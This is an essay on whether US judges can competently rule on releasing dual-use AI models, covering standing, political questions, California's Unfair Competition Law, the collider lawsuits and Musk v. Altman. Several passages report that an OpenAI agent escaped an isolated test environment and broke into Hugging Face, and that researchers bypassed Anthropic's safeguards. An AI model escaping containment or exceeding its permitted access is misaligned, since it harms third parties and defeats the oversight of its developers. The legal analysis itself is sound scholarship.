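# Can Judges Competently Decide Whether a Dual-Use AI Model Is Released?

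## What a dispute over releasing an AI model asks of a court

Since 2024, companies, customers, nonprofit groups and state officials have gone to court in the United States over how AI developers build, sell and release their models. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco judge to stop five companies, including Google and OpenAI, from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Four days later, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in the same court (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Other claimants have asked judges to restore access to models that federal officials had cut off or restricted.

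The models in these disputes are dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and seriously harmful purposes. The clearest case is a model that can find unknown software flaws, because the same search helps a program's owner repair it and an intruder break in. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites press reports that researchers had bypassed the safeguards on models made by the AI company Anthropic, and so reached their full ability to find such flaws and write working attack code. A judge has to consider who would get such a model, with which safeguards, and what those people could do without it, because the model can't simply be classed as "safe" or "dangerous".

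### Degrees of release

A model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking its developer. Release means making the model available to others, which a developer can do to varying degrees while keeping the weights to itself.

Before release, the company runs the model internally for research and testing, which can also be dangerous. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. A court order that forbade only release would not have prevented this.

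The narrowest release gives access to a few chosen partners. In late June 2026 the US Commerce Department let Anthropic supply its Mythos 5 model to organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The same day, Mayer Brown notes, another developer launched its new models to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Public access over the company's servers reaches far more people, but the model runs on the company's machines and users receive only its replies. The company can refuse requests, keep logs, tighten its safeguards or switch the model off, as Anthropic did with two models that June.

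A company that publishes the weights gives up all of those controls. People can copy the files, pass them on, and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A court can order the publisher to take the files down, but that order doesn't bind strangers abroad who already have copies, and the judge has no way of finding them all. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can't take back attack code the model has already written for users, but it can stop the model from writing more.

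A judge's mistake about releasing model weights is therefore harder to correct when it leads to publication. If a judge wrongly delays publication, the developer loses money and defenders go without a tool for some months, but an appeal can put most of that right. A successful appeal comes too late to undo a publication that a judge wrongly allowed or ordered.

### Four kinds of request

The nonprofits want to stop a release. To grant that, a judge has to predict what the next models will be able to do and whether the companies can keep them under control. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has asked for a more limited order that would require OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from risky practices. That might hold back a release without forbidding it.

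Requests to force a release are rarer. The closest is the suit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, over the company's turn from nonprofit to business, which AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* dates to August 2024. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* records argument at the trial about OpenAI's "open source" mission, its early aim of publishing its work for anyone to use. By then, though, Musk's main demands were damages, the removal of chief executive Sam Altman from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. In such a case the judge mostly has to interpret a promise, and the model's danger matters, if at all, as a reason not to hold the company to it.

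When a claimant asks a court to lift a government block, the judge considers whether officials had the power to impose it, followed the required procedure and gave adequate reasons. The judge can often settle such a case without deciding how dangerous the model is. Anthropic, for example, has sued over the Department of War (the Pentagon) designating it a risk to the military supply chain. Legion LegalTech, a legal software firm with developers in Canada, sued over the Commerce Department's June 2026 directive restricting two Anthropic models, as Stanciuc reported in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

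The remaining request concerns disclosure. California requires AI companies to disclose what their training data contains, and Musk's company xAI asked a federal judge to suspend that law. The judge refused, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* describes the state defending the refusal on appeal. Disclosure is also a by-product of other suits, because a claimant who gets far enough can demand the other side's internal records. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's lack of transparency hides the true extent of its violations, so those records may matter to the state nearly as much as the final order.

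| Case | Date | Court | Request | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk v. Altman | Filed 5 Aug 2024 | Federal trial court, Northern California | Undo OpenAI's for-profit turn | Dismissed as too late, 18 May 2026; Musk announced an appeal | AI Law Wiki |
| Anthropic v. Department of War | Filed 9 Mar 2026 | Federal trial court, Northern California | Lift a government block | Designation permanently blocked, 27 Aug 2026 | MeriTalk |
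| Anthropic v. Department of War | Filed 9 Mar 2026 | Federal appeals court, Washington DC | Lift a parallel block under another statute | Denied 25 Sept 2026; rehearing request pending in late Nov | Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* |
| Legion LegalTech v. United States | Filed 23 June 2026 | Federal trial court | Lift a government block | Pending at the end of June 2026 | Mayer Brown |
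| xAI's challenge to California's disclosure law | On appeal, July 2026 | Federal appeals court, Ninth Circuit | Avoid compelled disclosure | Suspension of the law refused; appeal argued in writing | Law360 |
| Irreplaceable Education Fund and others v. Anthropic and others | Filed 12 Nov 2026 | San Francisco Superior Court | Stop development and release | Newly filed | Swenson |
| California v. OpenAI | Filed 16 Nov 2026 | San Francisco Superior Court | Change practices, give up profits | Newly filed | Boone |

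No ruling in the table rests on a finding about how dangerous a model is. Musk lost because he missed a deadline. Anthropic won in California because the judge found unlawful retaliation and a denial of due process, and it lost in Washington because the judges held that the Secretary of War had acted within his authority.

### How a civil case runs

A civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff (the party suing) sets out the facts it alleges, the law it relies on and the order it wants. An outsider suing an AI company has seen little of its internal workings, so it uses public incidents and the company's own statements, as the nonprofits did. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July break-in, then quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, putting the chance that AI goes "really,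 really badly" at about 25 per cent. It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A party's own statements are usually good evidence against it, but these concern AI in general and give little evidence about any particular model.

The defendant can then ask the judge to throw the case out. On a motion to dismiss (a "demurrer" in California's state courts), the judge considers no technical evidence yet, but assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would make a valid claim. At this stage, in June 2026, a judge dismissed xAI's separate suit accusing OpenAI of taking its trade secrets. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had failed, even after rewriting its complaint once, to allege plausibly that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential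 information. xAI has appealed.

If the claim survives, discovery follows. Each side must hand over relevant documents and data and let the other side question its witnesses under oath. In a release case, discovery could include safety test results, records of misbehaviour, and perhaps access to the model itself. A protective order can limit who sees the material. Each side also hires experts, who write reports and face questioning, and the judge can exclude an expert whose methods look unreliable. If no important fact remains in dispute, the judge can then decide the case by summary judgment.

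Suits against the government usually involve little of this. The judge works from the administrative record, the file officials had in front of them when they acted. That limits what the court can learn, but it also shows when the file is weak. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin wrote "The record is slim" about the government's justification for its actions against Anthropic.

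A case goes to trial only if the parties still disagree about facts. When a plaintiff wants an order rather than money, the judge normally decides, with or without a jury's advice. Musk's case against OpenAI shows how little a trial may settle. *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that nine jurors heard three weeks of testimony and deliberated for two hours. Their verdict was advisory, and the judge adopted it. The Decoder (2026) reported that the verdict form shows answers only to questions about the time limit for suing.

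The losing side can appeal. Appeal judges decide questions of law afresh, but they generally accept the trial judge's findings of fact unless those are clearly wrong. They may therefore leave a trial judge's mistake about how a model works uncorrected.

Litigation takes longer than a model release. Musk's case took 21 months to reach a verdict. Anthropic's petition in Washington skipped the trial stage and was expedited, but still took 200 days from filing to judgment (docket, Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Wang (2026) noted that the judges at the hearing raised the difficulty of issuing a fixed ruling on a technology whose abilities and risks keep changing.

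The preliminary injunction, an order that holds while the case is pending, is therefore especially important in these disputes. A plaintiff can ask for one on the first day, and the judge may rule within weeks, based on written statements and before discovery has produced much evidence. Once the weights are published, later rulings may have no practical effect, so judges face the most consequential decision in the case when they know least about it.

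The party suing bears the burden of proof and must show that its version of the facts is more likely than not. The nonprofits must prove, to that standard, the facts that make the companies' conduct unlawful. They don't have to prove that disaster itself is more likely than not, and a one-in-four danger might be one of the facts that make the conduct unlawful. A small chance of catastrophe is harder to fit into the test for a preliminary injunction. Federal courts require the plaintiff to show that irreparable harm is likely, and in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008) the Supreme Court held that a mere possibility isn't enough. California's courts, including the one where the nonprofits sued, weigh the plaintiff's prospects of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. That arguably leaves more room for a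 small chance of enormous harm.

### What "competent" means

Lawyers call a court competent when it has the legal power to decide a case. Statutes and constitutional limits determine whether it has that power, but a court can have it and still be poorly suited to decide the case. Judges in the Washington case also asked whether Congress had given them authority to review the Pentagon's decision at all.

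Institutional competence is how well suited a body is to decide a question, given its information, procedures and powers. The appeals court had this in mind in April 2026, when it refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation and warned against "judicial management of how, and through whom" the military obtains AI during a war. The government had argued, as Law & Crime reported, that judicial deference is "at its apex" on predictions about national security. But a fair comparison has to include the weaknesses of officials as well as those of judges. Officials have intelligence and technical staff that judges lack, but they can also act on little evidence and for reasons that have little to do with risk, as Lin found they had.

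In the third and ordinary meaning, a competent judge is one who is likely to get the answer right. Whether a judge is competent in this sense is an empirical matter, and it depends heavily on the question. A judge who knows nothing about machine learning can reliably determine whether a plaintiff missed a deadline, but specialists disagree about whether a new model helps attackers more than defenders. A court may have all the legal power it needs, and better procedures than the available alternatives, and still get the second question wrong too often.

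### Three tests for a ruling

Older disputes over bomb designs, ciphers and pathogens show how rulings turned out, and three tests can at least be used to check the newer AI cases for the same faults.

The court has to understand the technical facts, and a ruling that misdescribes the technology is a bad sign even when the result looks sensible. In the Washington case, each side had 15 minutes to argue the whole case. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the judges pressed both sides on whether the "black box" nature of Anthropic's systems justified calling them a risk. The question is reasonable but tricky. Nobody can fully tell from a model's weights what it will do, and that is true of every large model, so opacity alone can't show that one supplier is riskier than another.

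The case itself could spread dangerous information, because court files are public unless a judge seals them. To decide whether the June directive was justified, a judge might need to see the method that reportedly got around Anthropic's safeguards, and a careless filing would make that method public. Sealing the files, however, shuts out the independent experts most likely to notice a technical mistake.

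A court would have to consider whether its order could be carried out. The Commerce Department's June directive shows the problem. It told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the two models. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that a rule about foreigners thus "effectively withdrew a technology globally". An injunction with the same restriction would have had the same result, whatever the judge intended.

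## Which of these cases a court will hear

A company that wants to end a release case early can argue that the court shouldn't hear it, whatever the truth about the model. It usually argues first that the person suing lacks standing, which requires an injury of a kind the law recognises. In federal court it may add that the dispute is a political question, which judges leave to Congress and the president. In California state court it can ask the judge to abstain. Judges often decide these points on a motion to dismiss. Narrower rules can also end a case. Musk missed a deadline, statutes limit review of export controls, and Legion's suit may be moot, meaning that an order could no longer make any difference.

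### Standing in federal court

Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), a plaintiff in federal court needs a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant's conduct caused, and that a favourable ruling is likely to remedy. Wildlife groups had challenged a rule that freed US agencies from checking whether projects they funded abroad endangered rare species. Two members had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka to see the animals' habitats and hoped to return some day. The Court found their plans too vague to show an imminent injury.

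The main difficulty in a case about catastrophe is showing that the harm is "imminent". In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers and journalists feared that the government would intercept their calls with contacts abroad. The Court held, by five votes to four, that a future injury must be "certainly impending" and that the plaintiffs' fears rested on a chain of guesses. It conceded in a footnote that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" instead, and later rulings repeat both phrases. No ruling attaches a number to either. Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI goes very badly would probably count as substantial if a judge believed it, but it has no date. A one-in-a-thousand chance would be much less certain to count, even with millions of lives at stake.

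Courts have accepted far smaller odds when the plaintiff is a large organisation. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge a rule on methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The rule added about 1 in 200,000 to a person's lifetime risk of skin cancer, but the council had nearly 500,000 members, so the rule could be expected to cause cancer in two to four of them.

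That reasoning works because each member runs a separate risk. With 500,000 separate chances of 1 in 200,000, the probability that at least one member falls ill is about 92 per cent. A catastrophe hits everyone or no one, so if its probability is 1 in 200,000, the probability that at least one member is harmed is also 1 in 200,000, however many people join. An organisation can therefore get a hearing over the pesticide and be refused one over the catastrophe, even though the expected number of victims among its members is 2.5 in both cases.

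Courts can refuse to hear cases about even ordinary safety risks. Public Citizen, one of the four nonprofits now suing the AI companies, challenged a federal standard for tyre-pressure warnings in cars. The Washington court dismissed the case in 2008 because the group hadn't shown that the standard substantially raised its members' chance of an accident.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has a somewhat gentler test, which is whether there is a "credible threat" that a probabilistic harm will occur. Plaintiffs don't have to say when. In *Clean Air Council, et al. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency, et al.* (2026), environmental groups sued over the risk of a rare industrial disaster involving hydrogen fluoride, a highly toxic chemical that some oil refineries use. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed the complaint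 for failing to allege a credible threat, and gave the groups leave to rewrite it. Refineries and hydrogen fluoride are much better understood than the next generation of AI models, so a plaintiff who fears a future model can expect at least as much trouble meeting this test.

Plaintiffs whom an AI system has already harmed have a better chance of being heard. Hugging Face could show an injury from the July break-in. To get an order against future conduct, it would also have to show a real threat that it would be harmed again. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a man whom police had choked could not seek an injunction against chokeholds, because he couldn't show that they were likely to choke him again.

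A court may also turn a case away because of the remedy the plaintiffs want, as in *Juliana v. United States*. Twenty-one young people sued the federal government in 2015 for promoting fossil fuels. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit accepted that climate change was injuring some of them, and that they had enough evidence for a trial on whether federal policy was a substantial cause. They still lost, two votes to one, because they wanted a judge to make the government plan the end of fossil fuel emissions. The majority held that this would require a court to supervise complex policy choices for decades. Judge Josephine Staton, dissenting, compared the government to one that shuts down its only defences while an asteroid approaches. The Ninth Circuit ordered the case closed for good in 2024.

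A plaintiff in an AI case could avoid part of this by asking for a narrower order. A judge can check within a day whether a company has obeyed an order not to publish a set of weights. An order to stop development until the models are safe would leave the judge deciding, year after year, what "safe" means. The Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that a remedy need only reduce the risk to some extent, which weakens the objection companies will raise that an order against them does nothing about their foreign rivals. That objection becomes much stronger once the weights are public.

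### Political questions

The modern political question doctrine comes from *Baker v. Carr* (1962), a challenge to Tennessee voting districts unchanged since 1901. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead and listed six signs that judges should leave a dispute alone. The Constitution may give the issue to another branch. There may be no "judicially discoverable and manageable standards" for deciding it. A ruling may depend on a policy choice that isn't for judges to make, or it may show disrespect to another branch. There may be an unusual need to stand by a political decision already made, or a risk of embarrassment if several branches give different answers.

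In practice the argument is usually about whether there is a legal standard for the court to apply. *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019) concerned voting maps that Republicans in North Carolina and Democrats in Maryland had drawn to favour themselves. One of the challengers' experts generated 3,000 maps of North Carolina by computer without using partisan data, and every one gave the Democrats at least one more seat than the real map did. Five justices still refused to decide whether the maps were lawful. They reasoned that some partisanship in drawing districts is allowed, and they found no standard in the Constitution for how much is too much. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, replied that a court could at least strike down the extreme outliers.

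Release cases can have the same gap. Testers can measure how often a model finds a flaw and turns it into a working attack, but the score doesn't determine how much of that ability is too much to release. A judge in an ordinary lawsuit, by contrast, already has a threshold to apply, though a vague one. In negligence cases, for example, juries have long decided whether someone took reasonable care, including with technologies that were new at the time.

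For that reason a private suit against a company rarely raises a political question. It concerns the company's duties under state law, and no other branch has decided the matter. The exceptions are suits against companies that acted with the government's backing. In *Corrie v. Caterpillar* (2007), the family of an American activist sued the maker of the Israeli army bulldozer that had killed her. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the case because the US government had paid for the bulldozers, so ruling against the company would have meant condemning American foreign policy. An AI company that supplied a model to the military at the government's request might make a similar argument, but a company that released a model to the public on its own initiative could not.

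Challenges to a security decision come closer to raising a political question, which courts will not decide, though the Supreme Court has made that doctrine harder to invoke. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), the parents of a boy born in Jerusalem wanted his passport to list "Israel" as his birthplace, as an act of Congress allowed. The State Department refused, and the lower courts called the dispute a political question. Eight justices disagreed, because the courts had to decide only whether the act was constitutional, as they often do with other laws, and not who had sovereignty over Jerusalem.

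Whether a court will hear a case therefore depends heavily on what the claim challenges. The appeals court in Washington refused in 2010 to decide whether a US missile strike on a Sudanese medicine factory had been justified. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the same court heard a case brought by a Chinese-owned company that the president had ordered to sell its wind farms near a US Navy site. It did not review the president's view of the danger, but held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. Anthropic's successful claims in California, for retaliation and denial of due process, likewise challenged the government's conduct rather than its view of the danger. A claim that officials had overestimated what its models could do would have been much more vulnerable to dismissal.

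### California's own rules

Lujan and Clapper interpret Article III of the US Constitution, which binds only federal courts. The nonprofits sued in a state court under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), California's statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, which has its own rule about who can sue. Until 2004 anyone could sue under it on behalf of the public. Voters ended that after law firms used it to pressure small businesses into settlements, and a private plaintiff must now have "lost money or property" because of the practice, though the sum can be tiny. The attorney general can sue without having lost anything, so the requirement doesn't apply to Bonta's suit against OpenAI.

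The leading case for organisations is *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The association, which represents doctors, objected to an insurer's policy that discouraged them from referring patients outside its network. Its staff had spent at least 200 hours advising doctors and dealing with the consequences. The California Supreme Court held that this time counted as lost money or property. An organisation can sue if it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens a mission it already had, as long as it didn't spend them on the lawsuit or preparing for it. Federal law is stricter here too. A year later, in a case about the abortion drug mifepristone, the US Supreme Court held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing".

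The difference matters for claims about catastrophe. Under the Aetna rule, the injury is money the organisation has already spent, so the judge can hear the case without estimating the odds of disaster. If the companies moved the suit to federal court, they couldn't win by arguing that the nonprofits lack federal standing, because a judge who agreed would have to send the case back to state court.

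The nonprofits still have to prove their own losses. The complaint opens with dangers to the public: an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, access to an Australian government health database, a false report to the Philadelphia police and a bypassed paywall on Georgia's vote counts. None of those victims is a plaintiff. Staff time that Heat Initiative took from other projects to deal with the effects of AI agents would count, for example, if the group can document the hours and separate them from work on the case.

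Each group has a different weakness. The Alliance for Secure AI has the mission most closely related to the case, but the companies can argue that a group set up to campaign about AI would have spent its budget that way anyway. Public Citizen has campaigned on consumer issues since 1971 and can more easily show that it diverted staff, but it may struggle to connect the diversion to each practice it wants to stop. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint challenges five practices, including the deployment of systems that hack other people's computers and the development of superintelligence. Money spent on the consequences of hacking is decent evidence of a loss from hacking but poor evidence of a loss from superintelligence, which nobody has yet released. A court will probably hear at least one plaintiff on at least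 one practice, and the narrower claims are on firmer ground than the demand for a freeze.

The companies' better argument is probably equitable abstention. California judges can refuse an injunction under the UCL when granting it would require them to do an agency's job, settle complex economic policy, or supervise an unduly burdensome order when better remedies exist. Two nursing home cases show how unpredictable this is. State law required 3.2 hours of nursing per patient per day. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeal court refused to enforce the figure because working out which homes and staff it covered was a task for the public health department. Five years later, in *Shuts v. Covenant Holdco*, another appeal court let a similar case proceed because the legislature had given residents the right to sue.

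A request to freeze frontier AI raises a much larger policy question than nursing hours, and the judge has no statutory figure to apply. But there is also no agency to defer to. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't create a body to license models. A judge who abstained would leave the matter to a legislature that has so far chosen to require disclosure. I expect abstention to defeat a general freeze more easily than an order about hacking, because breaking into computers is already a crime and the judge wouldn't have to invent a standard.

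### The collider cases

Courts have already faced a claim that a new technology might end the world. The Large Hadron Collider is a particle accelerator under the French-Swiss border, run by CERN, an organisation of European states. Before it started up in September 2008, a few critics argued that its collisions could destroy the Earth.

Two of them, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, sued in Hawaii without a lawyer. *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2008) records three ways they said it could happen. The collider might make a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that converts everything it touches, or a microscopic black hole that grows, or a magnetic monopole that sets off a runaway reaction. No American statute covered such dangers directly, so they sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies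 to study the environmental effects of "major Federal actions" before taking them. The government filed CERN's safety review, and the Nobel physicists Sheldon Glashow and Frank Wilczek joined a brief to the court.

Judge Helen Gillmor decided the case without weighing the physics. The United States had paid $531 million of a $5.84 billion construction bill, less than 10 per cent, and had a seat on CERN's council but no vote. She held that this was too little money and control to make the project a major federal action, so she had no jurisdiction. She accepted that scientists disagreed and that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists", but held that Congress hadn't passed the act to bring that debate into federal court. The plaintiffs would have gained little by winning, since the act could only have required a study.

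Wagner appealed, and in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled that he lacked standing. They found that he had alleged at most "potential adverse consequences", which wasn't a credible threat. They also found that the missing study hadn't caused "the alleged injury, destruction of the earth", and that an order against the US government wouldn't have stopped CERN, which wasn't a party. The three-page ruling sets no precedent and doesn't explain what would have made the threat credible.

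European plaintiffs also failed. A Swiss court dismissed one suit because CERN's treaties give it immunity, as Physics World reported, and the European Court of Human Rights sent a short email refusing to intervene, without giving reasons. Only the German courts dealt with the danger itself. A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, wanted her government to press CERN to limit the collider to energies that older machines had already reached. She lost in the administrative courts and went to the Federal Constitutional Court, whose order, BVerfG (2010), is the most careful judicial treatment of extinction risk in these cases.

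The judges accepted that the state has a duty to protect life, and that the greater the potential harm, the lower the probability needed to trigger that duty. Harm on an apocalyptic scale must be practically ruled out according to the current state of science. But a person who asks for protection has to show coherently that a danger exists, however large the feared disaster. She couldn't simply demand that the state disprove her warning. Parts of her theory contradicted accepted physics or had never been published, and even the scientists on her side claimed only that nobody had refuted their models. The court reasoned that if this were enough, anyone could stop any experiment by inventing a disaster to fit it.

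The court also said that the government must gather the available knowledge and assess the risk, and that judges check whether it has done so responsibly, without settling the scientific controversy themselves.

The order distinguishes the collider from nuclear power, where everyone agreed that the radioactivity was deadly and argued only about whether engineers could contain it. Advanced AI now looks more like the nuclear case, because the July break-in did happen and the companies' own leaders describe catastrophic risks. A plaintiff with this evidence would probably meet the German coherence requirement, at least for cyberattacks. She would still face the rule that officials assess the risk, and the duty falls on the state, not directly on the company.

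### Judging a risk without the physics

The law professor Eric Johnson argues in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that the judges gave up too easily, since American courts have the power to stop conduct merely because it is too dangerous. The best precedent is a 1946 case about a Kentucky coal mine whose digging might have sent a landslide onto a railway. The trial judge refused an injunction because a landslide was unlikely to hit a passing train. The appeal court reversed, holding that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

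Johnson accepts that judges can't check the physics, but says they can examine the people and the reasoning behind a safety claim. They can ask whether the underlying theory is new or changing quickly, whether there could be mistakes in the data or calculations, and whether the researchers might be victims of groupthink or have careers that depend on the answer. Courts regularly decide questions like these using sworn testimony and internal documents.

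The argument that CERN's collider was safe changed as physicists challenged it. Physicists declared in 1999 that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but in 2001 others showed that the collider might. A 2003 report relied on the theory that black holes evaporate. After a well-known physicist questioned that theory in 2004, CERN commissioned a new argument, which appeared in 2008. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* describes a later ruling in North Rhine-Westphalia that still relied on the 2003 report alongside the 2008 one.

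Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, adds an argument about very small probabilities. One of the physicists behind the 2008 paper mentioned odds below 1 in 10^40. That figure holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound, and roughly 1 in 100 life-science papers may contain errors serious enough for retraction. So the chance that the safety argument is wrong is vastly greater than the risk it calculates. Johnson is clear that a flawed safety argument doesn't make the machine dangerous. In symbols, the total risk is

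P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed).

The 1 in 100 is only the chance that the argument fails. Nobody knows the chance of disaster if it does fail, and for the collider that may also have been tiny. A judge needs some view of that second chance, which takes some physics, before concluding that an experiment is too risky because the reasoning behind it might be wrong. New theory and experts with a stake in the outcome are also normal in frontier research, so a judge who gave them too much weight would stop a lot of harmless work. Johnson worries that frivolous objectors could manipulate courts, and takes no position on whether a judge should have stopped the collider.

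In 2009 he listed "artificially intelligent machines" among the possible subjects of the next doomsday case, and his method suits AI companies better than it suited CERN. American courts can reach the companies, their safety claims change with every model, and a judge can compare what staff wrote internally with what the company told the public. But the test for bias gives an odd result, because CERN's physicists had an interest in calling their machine safe, while AI executives say in public that their products could be catastrophic. A judge would have to decide whether to treat those statements as a confession, a sincere forecast or advertising.

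### Who can't get in

The threshold rules are useful because they keep out people with a theory and no evidence, and they stop a single judge from setting national policy at the request of whoever files first. But they make it easier to challenge a restriction than a release. A developer that can't sell its model has lost money, and a customer who loses access has lost a service, so both have standing to fight a restriction. Someone who fears the release has usually lost nothing yet, which makes standing harder to show.

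Johnson objects that when judges use procedure to avoid such cases, a group of scientists ends up deciding for everyone, and "the rule of law is lost". With most risks, a court that turns away an early suit can still award damages later, and the prospect of paying them encourages care. A disaster that kills everyone, or that costs more than any company could pay, leaves no later case worth bringing. Gillmor and the German court both gave the usual reply, that legislatures and governments should decide. That is reasonable when they actually do decide, as Germany's government had done with the collider.

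I think the objection is largely right in federal court for risks that are small, shared by everyone and hard to put a date on. Congress can't fully fix this, because the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that plaintiffs need a concrete injury even when a statute gives them a right to sue. State courts are more open. State attorneys general can sue without having suffered a loss themselves, and Florida's has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, a request that Bot Mutiny listed as pending in mid-November. A state legislature could also let private groups sue over catastrophic risk without having lost money, much as California did until 2004.

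## "Benefit of humanity" as a legal standard

Elon Musk got past the threshold rules because he had given OpenAI money. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its founders wrote in its certificate of incorporation, the Delaware filing that created it, that its technology "will benefit the public". Musk argued that the company had abandoned that mission. Other developers have similar missions, including Anthropic, whose founding documents commit it to developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. If judges can enforce such commitments, they could in principle stop a release that violates the mission or order one that the mission requires.

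### What Musk first asked for

Musk sued in San Francisco's state court on 29 February 2024. Musk (2024), in *Complaint*, alleged a "Founding Agreement" with Altman and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, under which OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and publish its technology, "balancing only countervailing safety considerations". He had no signed contract, so he pieced the agreement together from the certificate and some emails. In the certificate, the founders had promised only to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

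Musk wanted an order that OpenAI keep making its research and technology available to the public. He also wanted the judge to declare that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do as wide a range of tasks as a human. The declaration mattered because Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had a licence that covered only technology short of AGI.

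Musk's evidence included GPT-4's scores, which were in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, in the 99th on a verbal reasoning test and 77 per cent on an advanced sommelier exam. He also quoted Microsoft researchers who had called the model an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. A judge could easily have checked the scores. But neither the complaint nor the law set a score at which a model counts as AGI, and the researchers' remark supports either conclusion. A declaration that GPT-4 was AGI would also have taken away some of Microsoft's rights, though Microsoft wasn't a defendant.

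The request for publication raised a different problem, because the judge would have had to consider whether publishing GPT-4's design was safe. Musk alleged that OpenAI kept the design secret for money and not for safety, but his own complaint called AGI perhaps the greatest existential threat of our time. The founders also hadn't agreed on what "open" meant. In January 2016, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote in an email that it would make sense to become less open as AI advanced and that the science needn't be shared, and Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI made the email public after Musk sued.

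Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI called the lawsuit "frivolous" and "incoherent". Musk withdrew it without giving a reason on 11 June 2024, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it. No judge has ruled on whether a model is AGI.

### A trust or a gift

Musk sued again that August, this time in federal court and with dozens of claims. The most important was breach of charitable trust. When a donor gives money to a charity for a specific purpose, the charity may hold it on trust and be barred from spending it on anything else. Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans* quotes an example that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers later gave the jury. A gift to a hospital for research on a particular disease creates a trust, but a gift to the hospital for its general work doesn't.

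In March 2025 she refused to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure while the case was pending. An injunction requires likely success, and she called the existence of a trust a "toss-up". Courthouse News noted that no contract or gift document set out terms. The founders' emails were "highly suggestive", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, but there was also evidence that Musk had considered making OpenAI for-profit himself.

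She largely agreed with him about the harm. Local News Matters reported that she wrote that using the public's money to convert a nonprofit causes "significant and irreparable harm", and Fortune (2025) read the order as a strong hint that she would block the conversion if a trust existed. She offered an early trial on that question, but it didn't begin until 27 April 2026, and OpenAI had completed its restructuring in October 2025. OpenAI was therefore able to restructure while the question was still a toss-up, as usually happens when a plaintiff can't get a preliminary injunction.

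By January 2026 the parties had exchanged documents, and the judge had much better evidence, which she set out in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Musk had given about $38 million. In September 2017 he threatened to stop unless his co-founders committed to the nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about it. That November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social mission.) In 2019 OpenAI moved its staff and nearly all its intellectual property into a new for-profit subsidiary.

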